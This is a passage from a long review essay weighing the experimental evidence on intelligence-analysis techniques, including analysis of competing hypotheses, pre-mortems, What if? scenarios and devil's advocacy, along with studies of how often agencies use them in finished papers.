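Defenders of ACH reply that these experiments leave out the conditions in which it should help most. Artner and colleagues noted that the early studies did not fully reproduce the way agencies work. The MITRE experiment measured individuals without group discussion, although Heuer thought ACH was well suited to collaboration because specialists can each fill in the rows they know about.

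Evidence on groups is scarce and mixed. Researchers who evaluated CACHE, a shared version of ACH software, in an intelligence classroom at the Naval Postgraduate School reported that such tools can support analysis and reduce confirmation bias. They also found that working together takes extra effort and can make the bias better or worse, depending on the members' initial views. Members who start out favouring different hypotheses may correct one another, but a team that already agrees, as the agencies largely did about Iraq, may fill in a matrix that confirms its shared view.

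The experiments were also short. The Iowa volunteers spent at most two hours on 60 items, while real problems can involve hundreds or thousands of reports that arrive over months. Cheikes and colleagues acknowledged this and called for tests with more evidence of lower reliability. ACH could work better on longer projects, since nobody can hold a thousand reports in mind and a matrix keeps the old ones in view. It could also work worse, because more reports mean more chances to count the same source twice.

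In *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter of her book on bias, Whitesmith pooled earlier experiments and found no compelling evidence that order effects or confirmation bias work differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere. She found that order effects probably depend on the amount and type of information, whether people rely on memory, and whether they must answer for their judgments. Those conditions differ between a laboratory and an agency, so experiments meant to apply to agencies should reproduce the agency's conditions, though they can be run in any office.

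In a 2009 lecture, Heuer also objected to using accuracy as the measure, arguing that researchers should assess the quality of the analysis because a judgment can only be as accurate as the information available at the time. His argument is reasonable for a single forecast about a coup. It applies much less to the tribe problem, where everyone had all the information needed to work out the right probability, and it doesn't apply to the bias experiments, which never scored accuracy.

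If, as the objection about realism holds, two hours with a case file reveals nothing about a two-month project, then the benefits of ACH in long projects are as unproven as the harms. None of the six experiments followed a team for that long. An agency could test this by randomly assigning some of its teams to use ACH on real questions for several months and having outsiders score the work without knowing which teams had used it.

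## Experiments on pre-mortems

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) recommended the exercise to managers and cited one experiment in its favour. Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published that experiment in 1989 as a study of how people explain events. They asked people for reasons why an event happened or might happen, and varied whether it was certain or only possible and whether it was in the past or the future. For the allied president, the contrast would be between asking analysts why he might fall this year and asking them to look back from January and explain why he fell.

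People who treated the event as a certainty gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as a possibility. Certainty made most of the difference, and moving an event from the future to the past had little effect by itself. But Jason Collins points out in *The premortem*, a set of online notes, that Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones could have been better or worse than the rest.

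Klein stated the finding more strongly, writing that people who picture an event as having already happened are 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons" for it. That is a claim about accuracy, but the finding was a count of reasons. Checking whether a reason is correct requires finding out what actually caused the event.

The figure changed again in EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a guide for the contractors who run US Department of Energy sites. The guide cites Klein's article for the claim that the method improves the ability to identify risks "by up to 30%". The original figure was an average, and it applied to explanations of an event rather than risks to a project. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016), in a handbook chapter on reducing bias, stayed closer to the original. They wrote that people who look back on an imagined failure tend to think of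 causes they would miss when looking ahead. They thought this should in principle temper excessive optimism, but said the idea needed more research.

The 1989 experiment supports one feature of Klein's procedure, that the leader announces the failure as a fact instead of asking what might go wrong. But a team could list more reasons without listing better ones, lose confidence without becoming better calibrated, or do both without making its project more successful. Later researchers have studied the lists of reasons and the teams' confidence much more than whether the projects succeeded.

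### Whether teams name better risks

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff published the most careful test of quality in 2016. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers from government and the defence industry to teams of four to six. About half the participants learned to run a pre-mortem, and the others learned standard brainstorming.

Every team then received the same plan, which was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had only a contact fuse. A contact fuse sets off the warhead when the torpedo hits something, while a proximity fuse sets it off when the torpedo comes close. The teams had 45 minutes to list the risks and recommend changes. The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew which unexpected problems had occurred.

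A panel of senior academics scored the lists without knowing which method had produced them. They rated each risk for creativity and plausibility, and counted it as a "quality risk" if it scored above 70 on both. They rated each change to the plan for creativity and usefulness in the same way. The panel also checked whether any of the team's risks matched the historical project's "black swans", the hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic risks that its planners had missed.

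The pre-mortem teams named significantly more quality risks, proposed better changes and were more successful at identifying the black swans. The last result is the most important because it partly provides what the 1989 experiment lacked, a check on whether the answers were correct. The black swans later caused trouble in a real project, so teams were right to name them, whatever a panel thought.

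The result comes from one project with only about 20 teams, since its 101 participants worked in groups of four to six. Team members influence each other's ideas, so the number of teams matters more than the number of people. The definition of a quality risk also favours surprising ideas. For example, "the supplier will deliver the fuses late" might be the most likely cause of failure and still score too low on creativity to count. In the dissertation *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which has the same title as the article, Gallop reports that the pre-mortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that it did not do better in all of them.

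An earlier experiment in a different profession had a similar result. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, describes a 2009 study by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa, who asked 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms to identify fraud risks. Auditors who used a pre-mortem named more risks, and better ones, than those who brainstormed. Two separate groups of researchers have therefore found that pre-mortems help experienced people identify risks in their own field. Few tests of ACH have found a similar benefit with such participants.

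Klein's stories suggest why. In one, a team was preparing algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. A member who had been silent through a long opening meeting said during the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. The exercise gave people a reason to say what they already knew. But both of the stories that Klein tells at length end with the team fixing the problem. He gives no example of a pre-mortem that found nothing, or of a team that spent money on a danger that never arose.

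A larger record comes from the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where contractors treat radioactive waste. EFCOG examined 39 pre-mortems there, which identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each. A session took about three hours. For 19 of the projects, EFCOG could compare the pre-mortem with later reviews in which staff went through the project one activity at a time. Of the 425 risks on those projects' final lists, 313 (74%) had come from the pre-mortem.

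EFCOG concluded that the pre-mortem finds risks far more efficiently than other techniques, but the pre-mortem always came first. Whichever method a team uses first will find the obvious risks, and the next will find only what remains. The later reviews added 112 risks that the pre-mortems had missed. Perhaps 20 of these were serious, since serious risks made up about a fifth of those found at each stage.

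### What happens to confidence

In 2010 Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested whether a pre-mortem makes people less sure of a plan. They asked 178 university students to evaluate a lockdown plan for the H1N1 influenza pandemic. Some students did a pre-mortem, while others listed the plan's pros and cons, listed only the cons, or wrote a general critique. The rest formed a control group.

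Confidence in the plan fell about twice as far after a pre-mortem as after either kind of list. The comparison with the cons-only list is the most informative because both groups looked only for faults. The pre-mortem group also assumed that the plan had failed, and the researchers attributed part of the effect to treating failure as certain, as Mitchell and her colleagues had for the longer lists of reasons.

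The students then proposed solutions, and confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. This recovery is hard to interpret because nobody carried out the plan, with or without the changes. The students were right to feel more confident if officials would adopt the solutions and the solutions would work, but writing an answer to every objection may reassure people even if the answers are poor.

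Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, used a plan closer to students' lives, in which a university responded to a possible security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password or lose access. The 53 students either imagined that the plan had failed, imagined that it had succeeded, or did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the pre-mortem group than in the other two, by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a large effect. Imagining success made no clear difference compared with the unrelated task.

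The researchers also compared people who did the pre-mortem alone with people who shared their ideas in groups, and found no significant difference in confidence. With 43 students, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Klein's pre-mortem combines silent writing with discussion, and we can't tell from this test how much each contributes.

The researchers measured a reduction in confidence in these experiments, though writers often describe it as a reduction in overconfidence, as Dickinson does for the influenza experiment. The researchers did not know how likely the lockdown or the change of passwords was to succeed, so they could not know whether the students had been too confident.

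A pre-mortem that lowers a team's confidence can save money or lose it, depending on whether the team was overconfident. Suppose two teams each give their plan an 85% chance of success, and a pre-mortem lowers both estimates to 70%. If plans like the first team's succeed 60% of the time, its error shrinks from 25 points to 10. If plans like the second team's succeed 90% of the time, its error grows from 5 points to 20. Suppose also that each plan costs $10 million and returns $13 million if it works, so it is worth carrying out only if its chance of success is above about 77%. Both teams would have gone ahead before the pre-mortem, and both now cancel. The first team avoids an expected loss of $2.2 million, while the second gives up an expected gain of $1.7 million.

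Whether people resemble the first team or the second depends on who they are and what they are judging. Soll and colleagues cite a study in which chief financial officers gave ranges for yearly stock-market returns that they were 80% sure would contain the true figure. Only 33% of the ranges did. Weather forecasters, who get training and quick feedback, are well calibrated about the weather. If an analysis office's forecasts are already underconfident, like those Mandel and colleagues described, a routine pre-mortem that pushed its probabilities closer to 50% would make them less accurate. An office that scores its past forecasts can find out which team it resembles before deciding how much weight to give the exercise.

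Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run pre-mortems in government, warn of the same danger. They write that some participants may use the exercise to water down a strategy or drag out the process in a futile attempt to remove all risk, and that a very low-risk plan may have little or no benefit. According to ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, Klein's course now includes a "Double-Barreled" variant, meant to balance the risks of a plan against the risks of doing nothing.

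### Whether the lists lead to better results

A list of risks helps a team only if the team can act on them and does. Linnea Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer found problems with both conditions in *Problems with Premortems*, which describes three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, recruited online. The three main studies were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

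The participants predicted the results of basketball play-offs or fantasy football, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they could solve. Some then imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons. Others imagined doing well, which the researchers call a "preparade", or imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad. In some of the studies, another group was not asked to imagine an outcome. Everyone then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

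The pre-mortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did it tended to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, rather than on their own skill or effort, which is known as a self-serving attribution bias. The researchers found no difference between the groups in how much people did to improve their results.

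Blaming luck in advance is sometimes reasonable, since a basketball prediction can fail because a star player is injured. The charge of bias is more convincing for health goals and anagrams, which depend more on the person's own effort. The participants also worked alone on their own goals, with no colleague to suggest a less flattering explanation. In Klein's version, the project manager has to listen while everyone else reads out reasons for the failure, some of which will concern the manager.

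The sports studies are the closest of these experiments to the CIA's pre-mortem of a judgment, because people imagined that their own predictions had failed. The CIA's exercise is meant to bring out the analysts' own mistakes. But an analyst who behaved like the participants, asked to imagine that a president expected to stay in power had fallen, would write that the cause was a flood nobody could have foreseen. That explanation may be true, but it gives the team nothing to fix. The leader would probably do better to ask separately for reasons within the team's control.

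Even when people name causes of failure they could control, they may not act on them. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that spent a year developing video games. In pre-mortems early in the year, the teams gave an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways of dealing with them. Many of the reasons were within their power to change, such as poor communication or games with too many levels. Yet few teams revised their plans to make the game simpler, which surprised the researchers.

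People who enjoy a project may find it easier to add a precaution than to give up a feature. The teams may also have been right that their designs were manageable. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers could not tell whether teams that skipped the exercise would have planned differently.

The best evidence that pre-mortems improve results comes from *Premortem light* (2016), which reports a field test with 48 officer cadets at Michigan Technological University. Small teams each attempted six unfamiliar challenges, using a shortened pre-mortem to check their plans for three and their usual method for the other three. With the pre-mortem, the teams made better plans, were less likely to fixate on one approach and made significantly fewer errors. They took no more time overall.

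This design has two strengths that the classroom experiments lack. The cadets carried out their plans, so the researchers could count mistakes instead of relying on opinions. Each team also used both methods, so a particularly able team could not make one method look better than the other. But the cadets knew which method they were using and may have tried harder with the new one. The challenges also ended soon after the planning did, whereas in a three-year project the people who named a risk may have moved to other jobs by the time it matters.

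Longer projects have produced weaker evidence. Dickinson describes an experiment by Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford with 187 undergraduates in six classes. Teams that did a pre-mortem became better at seeing things from one another's point of view, and this lasted through the semester. They also took steps to improve their results. These are good signs, but a team whose members understand one another can still hand in poor work. The Savannah River record covers almost eight years of real projects, but EFCOG evaluated the speed of the exercise and the risks it identified, and did not compare the costs or delays of projects that used it with those of projects that did not.

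Government may be the hardest place to collect such evidence. Miller and Rosenblum feared that the results of a pre-mortem, or even news that officials had held one, could leak to the press or Congress and weaken support for a strategy, so they held theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. That may make people more candid, but officials then have no list to return to when the strategy runs into trouble, and nobody can check later whether they named the right dangers.

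## Experiments on scenarios, imagined events and devil's advocacy

No published experiment seems to have compared analysts who used What if? analysis or high-impact/low-probability analysis with analysts who did not. Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence on whether individual techniques correct the errors they target. In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart (2015) evaluated twelve core techniques and found moderate to strong support for three, but the three did not include What if? analysis or high-impact/low-probability analysis.

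The evidence is therefore indirect. Psychologists have studied how imagining an event, explaining it or considering an alternative affects people's probability estimates, and analysts do all three in a What if? analysis. Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, had experts do scenario exercises that closely resemble this technique. Other researchers have tested devil's advocacy, another of the Primer's contrarian techniques. Most of the participants were students or outside experts, not analysts writing for policymakers.

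### Imagining and explaining an event

Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. The first group thought a Carter victory more likely than the second group did, although neither had learned anything new about the race. The usual explanation is that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind, and imagining it makes it come to mind more easily.

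Explaining an event has a similar effect. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross and his colleagues gave people the case history of a psychiatric patient and asked them to explain a later event in his life, such as a suicide or a run for public office. People who explained an event then thought it more likely, even when they knew from the start that it was hypothetical. A What if? team does something close to this when it explains how the allied president fell, knowing that he is still in office.

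Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In a 1985 study, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students that an illness was spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the illness, those who imagined having the easily pictured symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, but those who tried to imagine the vague symptoms thought they were less likely to. A What if? team that struggles to write a convincing story might conclude that the event is less likely than it had thought, and the least familiar events are the hardest to write stories about.

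LeCompte reports that in Tetlock's work with political experts, described in *Expert Political Judgment*, imagining a scenario raised its judged likelihood more for specialists than for people outside their field, and more when the scenario involved change. Adding detail made the errors worse. A What if? paper is a detailed story about sudden change, written by specialists. The team treats the event as past so that it doesn't have to argue about how likely the event is, but its view of that likelihood may still change.

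### Considering an alternative

The same tendency can improve a judgment. In a 1980 experiment by Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people answered two-choice general-knowledge questions and gave the probability that they had chosen correctly. Writing down a reason why their answer might be wrong brought their confidence closer to how often they were right. Writing down a reason why it might be right made little difference, presumably because they had already thought of such reasons.

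In 1995 Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that explaining any plausible alternative outcome reduced the bias, even if it wasn't the opposite of what a person expected. For the allied president, this suggests that analysts could benefit from explaining how he might stay in office and expel the Americans, as well as how a coup might happen.

All these results fit the idea that people give more weight to whatever they have just thought through. Thinking about alternatives moves analysts' probabilities in the right direction if they had neglected those alternatives, but too far if they had already given them enough weight. Koriat and his colleagues had the answers to their questions, so they could tell that people were overconfident. Analysts about to begin a What if? exercise usually don't know whether they are giving the alternatives too little weight or too much.

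### Why a detailed story persuades

A story becomes less probable with each step it adds, because every step has to happen. Suppose that a What if? paper gives the president's fall four steps: the army's pay falls late, foreign observers reject the election, the police shoot protesters, and soldiers refuse to clear the square. Suppose too that each step has a 70% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is then:

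**0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24**

The chance falls to 49% after two steps and 34% after three. A fifth step at 70% would bring it to 17%.

Readers tend to feel the opposite, because each step gives a reason for the next. Late pay makes the soldiers' refusal easier to believe, so a story that includes it seems more convincing than a bare statement that soldiers will refuse. A reader who remembers that each step seemed more likely than not on its own may also give the whole story a probability of about 70%.

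At a forecasting conference in 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more probable. They asked one group of professionals how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The group that read about Poland gave the higher probability. But the longer description cannot be more probable, because relations end in every future that fits it.

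Analysts can use the same arithmetic to check a story. The analysts who follow the allied country put the president's chance of losing office, by any route, at 5%. A single story with four steps at 50% each would have a chance of just over 6%, which is more than that total. A team that put a number on each step would have to decide whether the steps are less likely than 50% or the 5% is too low.

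Even if one story of how a president could fall is unlikely, the fall itself may be more likely, because it could happen in other ways. Readers who reject one far-fetched coup story may wrongly feel that they have assessed the risk of coups in general.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from political experts. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he divided them into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes forecast better. Consultants were selling scenario exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence, so he expected that such exercises might make hedgehogs think more like foxes. He tested the exercises on two topics, the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy.

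In the Canadian exercise, he first asked the experts whether the country would split, then asked them about a large set of more specific futures that combined separatist election results, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of bitterness between the sides. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the experts' probabilities added up to 100% for the simple question, but to an average of 158% for the specific futures. The foxes' total was 209%. The scenario exercise itself produced the unpacking effect seen in the tribe experiment.

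The exercise also made forecasts less accurate, and it harmed foxes, the better forecasters, without helping hedgehogs, who had the most to gain from it. Econlib (2006) reports that the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, and that foxes who specialised in the subject were the most prone to this. Hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that did not fit their theories, according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, and their scores did not change.

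Scenario exercises commonly end by having people adjust their numbers to total 100%. This makes the numbers coherent but doesn't undo the inflation. In an invented example, an expert starts with an 80% chance that Canada stays together and a 20% chance that it breaks up. After working through four break-up scenarios, the expert gives them 25%, 20%, 18% and 15%, which total 78%, and leaves the chance of staying together at 80%. The total is now 158%. Dividing everything by 1.58 gives 51% for staying together and 49% for breaking up, so the chance of a break-up has more than doubled without any new evidence.

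Tetlock's foxes did something similar. They kept much of the shift when they made their numbers coherent, which lowered their accuracy to the hedgehogs' level. The hedgehogs mostly went back to their original forecasts. An expert who wrote as many stories about Canada staying together as about its breaking up might avoid some of the problem, since both sides would be inflated before the numbers were made coherent. Some of the problem would probably remain, because imagining change had a stronger effect than imagining continuity.

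The evidence for the loss of accuracy is weaker than the evidence for the incoherence. Canada stayed together, but the separatists lost the 1995 referendum in Quebec by only about one percentage point. If Quebec had left, the foxes' higher probabilities would have looked more accurate. The totals of 158% and 209% would have been wrong whatever happened.

LeCompte also describes a benefit for experts, who tend to remember their past forecasts as better than they were. An exercise that took them back through the conditions of the time partly corrected their memories. The National Academies list this kind of hindsight among the factors that contribute to experts' overconfidence. Scenarios might therefore help an agency review an old estimate. But when Tetlock had experts imagine histories that never happened, their probabilities again added up to well over 100%.

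### Whether agencies use scenarios to predict

According to Artner and colleagues, Heuer and Pherson replied that Tetlock had tested scenarios for a purpose they do not serve in intelligence, because agencies use them to outline several futures that policymakers may face, not to predict which will happen.

This is a fair answer to the criticism that scenarios make poor forecasts, since a paper can prompt useful precautions even if its writers' probabilities are wrong. But it assumes that people can imagine an event without changing how likely they think it is, and the experiments on imagination suggest that they can't. The analysts who write a What if? paper in March will also give a probability for the president's survival in June. They could reduce the problem by writing down their probabilities before the exercise and changing them afterwards only if they have new evidence.

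If scenarios are meant to widen the range of futures people consider, researchers can test whether they do. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, using a common planning method that asks people for the two most extreme outcomes that are still plausible. Participants considered either further waves of coronavirus in Britain or the British housing market, and gave low and high values for outcomes such as the number of deaths. The researchers asked some participants for "probable" extremes, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones.

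People thinking about "surprising" outcomes gave more extreme values than the others. The values for "probable" and "plausible" did not differ significantly, and a follow-up showed that participants understood the two words similarly. The researchers argue that people judge plausibility by what has happened before, so the word keeps them close to what they already expect. A What if? team that sets out to write a plausible history may have the same difficulty, and could easily use a different word. But extreme numbers are easy to produce, and the experiment didn't test whether the wider ranges were more useful or more likely to contain the real outcome.

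Scenarios may also work better when people learn them together with the rules of probability. In a later forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped run, forecasters received less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario lesson covered assumptions, drivers, and best and worst cases, and also taught that the probabilities of the options must add up to 100%. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls the training a rare exception to the weak record of attempts to reduce people's biases through teaching. Since the scenario lesson included the 100% rule, which Tetlock's experts had broken, we can't tell from it whether imagining scenarios helps by itself.

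### Correcting one bias by causing its opposite

In their 2018 paper *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argued from findings like these that a technique meant to reduce one bias can cause the opposite one. Most biases have an opposite. An analyst can be too confident or not confident enough, and can cling to an old belief or abandon it too readily. Designers of the techniques treat a bias as an error in one direction, so they assume that less of it is always better. Agencies would not notice the overcorrection, because they don't measure how large the original error was or where the analysts ended up.

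Their argument applies to all four techniques.

| Technique | Error it targets | Opposite error it could cause |
|---|---|---|
| What if? analysis | Assuming that present trends will continue | Overestimating the chance of sudden change |
| High-impact/low-probability analysis | Neglecting unlikely events | Treating unlikely events as likely |
| Pre-mortem | Too much confidence in a plan | Too little confidence in a sound plan |
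| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Clinging to a favoured hypothesis | Rejecting a true hypothesis too readily |

The danger is clearest for What if? analysis, because Tetlock's experts already overestimated the probability of change, and specialists did so more than people outside their field. Simple rules that extended recent trends forecast better than the experts did. An exercise that makes change seem more likely would have made most of these experts' forecasts less accurate.

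Defenders of the exercise can answer that analysts use it to challenge a confident consensus, whose members may well have stopped thinking about change. The agencies have also been surprised by the fall of governments, as in Iran. But people remember governments that fell unexpectedly much better than those that lasted as everyone expected, so a list of surprises is weak evidence of how often analysts are too sure of stability.

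Another defence is that overestimating a danger does less harm than missing it, which is sometimes true but depends on the numbers. In the earlier example, the agreement for a second airfield pays for itself only if the chance of losing the air base is above 1%. If the real chance is 0.5% and a vivid paper raises the estimate to 1.5%, the government signs an agreement that costs twice what it saves on average. Policymakers can allow for the serious harm of a missed warning themselves, but only if analysts haven't already raised their probability to account for it.

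The 2018 paper also questions whether the techniques reduce noise, meaning random differences between people's judgments of the same evidence. Designers assume that breaking a problem into small parts makes judgments steadier, but Chang and colleagues said nobody had tested this and thought it could well make them less steady. In the four-step story, for example, an analyst who gives each step 60% and another who gives each step 80% seem to disagree only moderately, but their probabilities for the whole story are 13% and 41%. The argument about noise is more speculative than the one about opposite biases, which has direct evidence from Tetlock's scenario exercises.

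### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate could avoid some of these problems by arguing against a judgment without asking colleagues to imagine a particular event. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an assigned critic has the same effect as a colleague who really disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of these experiments. Each participant considered a case about compensation and learned on the first ballot that two others favoured a low sum, as she did. In one condition a third person, B, agreed as well. In the others B argued for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written the arguments in advance, so the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used the same words. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts, and the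 researchers counted them and recorded whether each was the participant's own or repeated what others had said.

The devil's advocate mainly led participants to think of more support for their existing view, while the sincere dissenter led them to think more widely. Since both made the same arguments, the difference must have come from what the listeners believed about the speaker. Artner and colleagues likewise report that devil's advocacy has sometimes raised people's confidence in their preferred hypothesis. A team that has answered an official critic may feel that it has tested its judgment, even though nobody in the room doubted it.

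One possible explanation is that listeners did not know what the advocate really thought. To test this, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of advocate: one whose own opinion was unknown to the group, one who openly agreed with the assigned position and one who openly disagreed with it. The measure this time was the number and quality of the solutions people produced. The sincere dissenter did better than all three advocates, including the one who believed the assigned argument.

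In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. She also said that much of a majority's power comes from being unanimous, so even a dissenter who is wrong frees others to disagree.

This gives agencies a reason to look for real disagreement before appointing a devil's advocate. A manager could ask each analyst privately for a probability and invite the one furthest from the rest to explain theirs first. If one analyst on the allied country's team gives the president a 70% chance of survival while the others give 95%, that analyst is probably a better critic than a colleague assigned the role by lot. If everyone says 95%, an appointed advocate may be the best critic available. The experiments don't show how much an advocate helps in that case, or whether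 sincere dissent leads to more accurate forecasts.

### Why the reviews disagree

A 2023 review of three techniques by a psychologist at a German federal university was more favorable to devil's advocacy. It found that research supports brainstorming and devil's advocacy but not ACH. Coulthart had earlier supported all three, based on a sample drawn from more than 2,000 studies, and published an evaluation of twelve core techniques in a journal in 2017.

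The disagreement about devil's advocacy comes largely from what researchers compared it with. Nemeth compared advocates with sincere dissenters, and the advocates did worse. The 2023 review drew on experiments on prediction and group decisions, including some in which group members each held different information. The two sets of findings are compatible because an appointed critic can be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one.

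Many of the experiments also measure success differently. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Some used devil's advocacy, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which the group debates two plans that rest on opposing assumptions. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions but took longer, so whether the technique succeeded depends on which measure a reviewer uses. Neither measure shows whether it made judgments more accurate. Since both methods are forms of organised dissent, the comparison also can't show that either is better than an ordinary discussion.

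The reviews agree more about brainstorming than their verdicts suggest. Coulthart found that working face to face makes people less creative, and the research behind the 2023 review includes many comparisons of groups with the same number of people working alone. The people working alone usually produce more ideas, not counting duplicates. The evidence supports having people write down their ideas separately before they meet, as in Klein's pre-mortem, much more than it supports the usual meeting in which everyone calls out suggestions.

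The reviews disagree most about ACH, and much of the disagreement is due to when they were written. Coulthart finished his dissertation in 2015, before four of the six experiments that later reviewers considered had appeared. He also found that weighting the evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and a small experiment with 21 graduate students suggested the same. These findings support comparing hypotheses systematically, but they count against ACH's distinctive rule of looking for evidence against each hypothesis.

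## What happens when agencies use the techniques

Almost everyone in these experiments used a technique because a researcher asked them to. Analysts in an agency have deadlines and managers to satisfy, and many can decide whether to use a technique. Evidence from inside the agencies is scarcer and weaker than evidence from the experiments, but it shows how often the techniques reach finished work and what happens to them there.

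### Sixty-three intelligence papers

In their 2014 pilot study, Artner and colleagues read 63 finished papers and looked for signs of a structured technique. Twenty-nine were CIA intelligence assessments, the agency's longest form of current analysis, which it had posted on an internal site over two weeks in July 2014. The researchers chose the CIA because it puts particular weight on the techniques, and long papers because they expected to find the techniques there most often. Another 14 came from the National Intelligence Council, which draws on analysts from across the agencies, and were posted the same month. The other 20 were a random selection of CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013 on four issues.

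| Group | Papers | Papers showing a technique | Techniques found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments | 29 | 6 | Alternative scenarios (3), key assumptions check, Team A/Team B, indicators |
| National Intelligence Council | 14 | 4 | Alternative scenarios (2), What if? analysis, indicators |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | 20 | 8 | Alternative scenarios (5), brainstorming, indicators, historical analogies |
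| All | 63 | 18 | |

The total is 29%. Two of the council's four papers used the technique only in a box or an appendix. Scenarios account for 10 of the 18. One paper used What if? analysis, and no paper visibly used ACH, high-impact/low-probability analysis or a pre-mortem.

The count includes only techniques that a reader could see in the text. An analyst might fill in an ACH matrix and never mention it, and a pre-mortem is even easier to leave out because its results are corrections to a draft. Artner and colleagues thought hidden use was unlikely in most of the CIA assessments, because almost all of them had a note describing the research design, and the ones without a visible technique did not discuss rival hypotheses in any detail.

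The What if? paper came from an exercise involving several agencies. The analysts worked out what could have set off a harmful event, what could affect its timing, and who might have carried it out, against which targets and by what methods. Following the technique, they did not estimate how likely the event was. The reviewers considered the paper a strong warning but did not report whether anyone acted on it.

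### What the reviewers judged better

Artner and colleagues compared the papers against the standards in Directive 203, and on several of them the technique made no visible difference. Nearly all the papers were relevant to American security, and few of either kind consistently described how reliable their sources were. The papers with a technique were somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgments and setting out a logical argument, and clearly better at considering alternatives. Most of the CIA assessments without a technique forecast a single outcome in which present conditions or trends continued, and did not question the assumptions behind it.

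The reviewers also found faults in the papers that used techniques. Most writers of scenarios did not explain how they arrived at them, and some listed signs to watch for that were too general to detect. The Team A/Team B paper did not say whether its two teams really disagreed or were performing an exercise. This matters because Nemeth found that sincere and assigned dissent affect people differently.

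Papers that use the techniques do better on alternatives almost automatically. A paper built around three scenarios, for example, contains alternatives because the technique consists of writing them. The alternatives are of some use to a policymaker who would otherwise get one forecast, but including them doesn't show that they were the right ones.

The other advantages could easily come from differences in the analysts and their circumstances. Suppose that analysts write good papers 80% of the time with long deadlines and 40% of the time with short ones, whether or not they use a technique. Suppose too that 20 of the 63 papers had long deadlines, and that analysts used a technique in 14 of those and in 4 of the other 43. About 71% of the papers with a technique would then be good, against 45% of those without one, even though the techniques had no effect.

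The topics differed as well. Every paper that used a technique dealt with an open question about the future, while some of the others dealt with matters of fact, for which scenarios would have been pointless. When the reviewers judged the papers, they also knew which ones had used a technique.

RAND's researchers did not assess whether any of the papers in their pilot study proved accurate. For later studies, they suggested choosing factual questions that agencies could not answer at the time but can answer now, such as the properties of a secret weapon that an army has since used in battle. They warned that scoring accuracy carelessly would reward analysts who stick to easy questions. RAND's summary describes the results as not definitive, and the researchers presented the pilot as a small demonstration of how the agencies could study their own work.

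### Why analysts use or avoid the techniques

By 2014 the agencies had been promoting the techniques for about ten years, so 18 papers out of 63 is not many. To find out why, Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency and later interviewed 15 of them. One in three said they never used the techniques.

Analysts with training were more likely to use the techniques. The link had a Cramér's V of 0.41, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one), and chance alone would produce a link that strong about once in a thousand surveys. Analysts who thought the techniques valuable also used them more, but that link was weaker (0.23) and only just statistically significant. Coulthart found no significant relation between using the techniques and working under time pressure.

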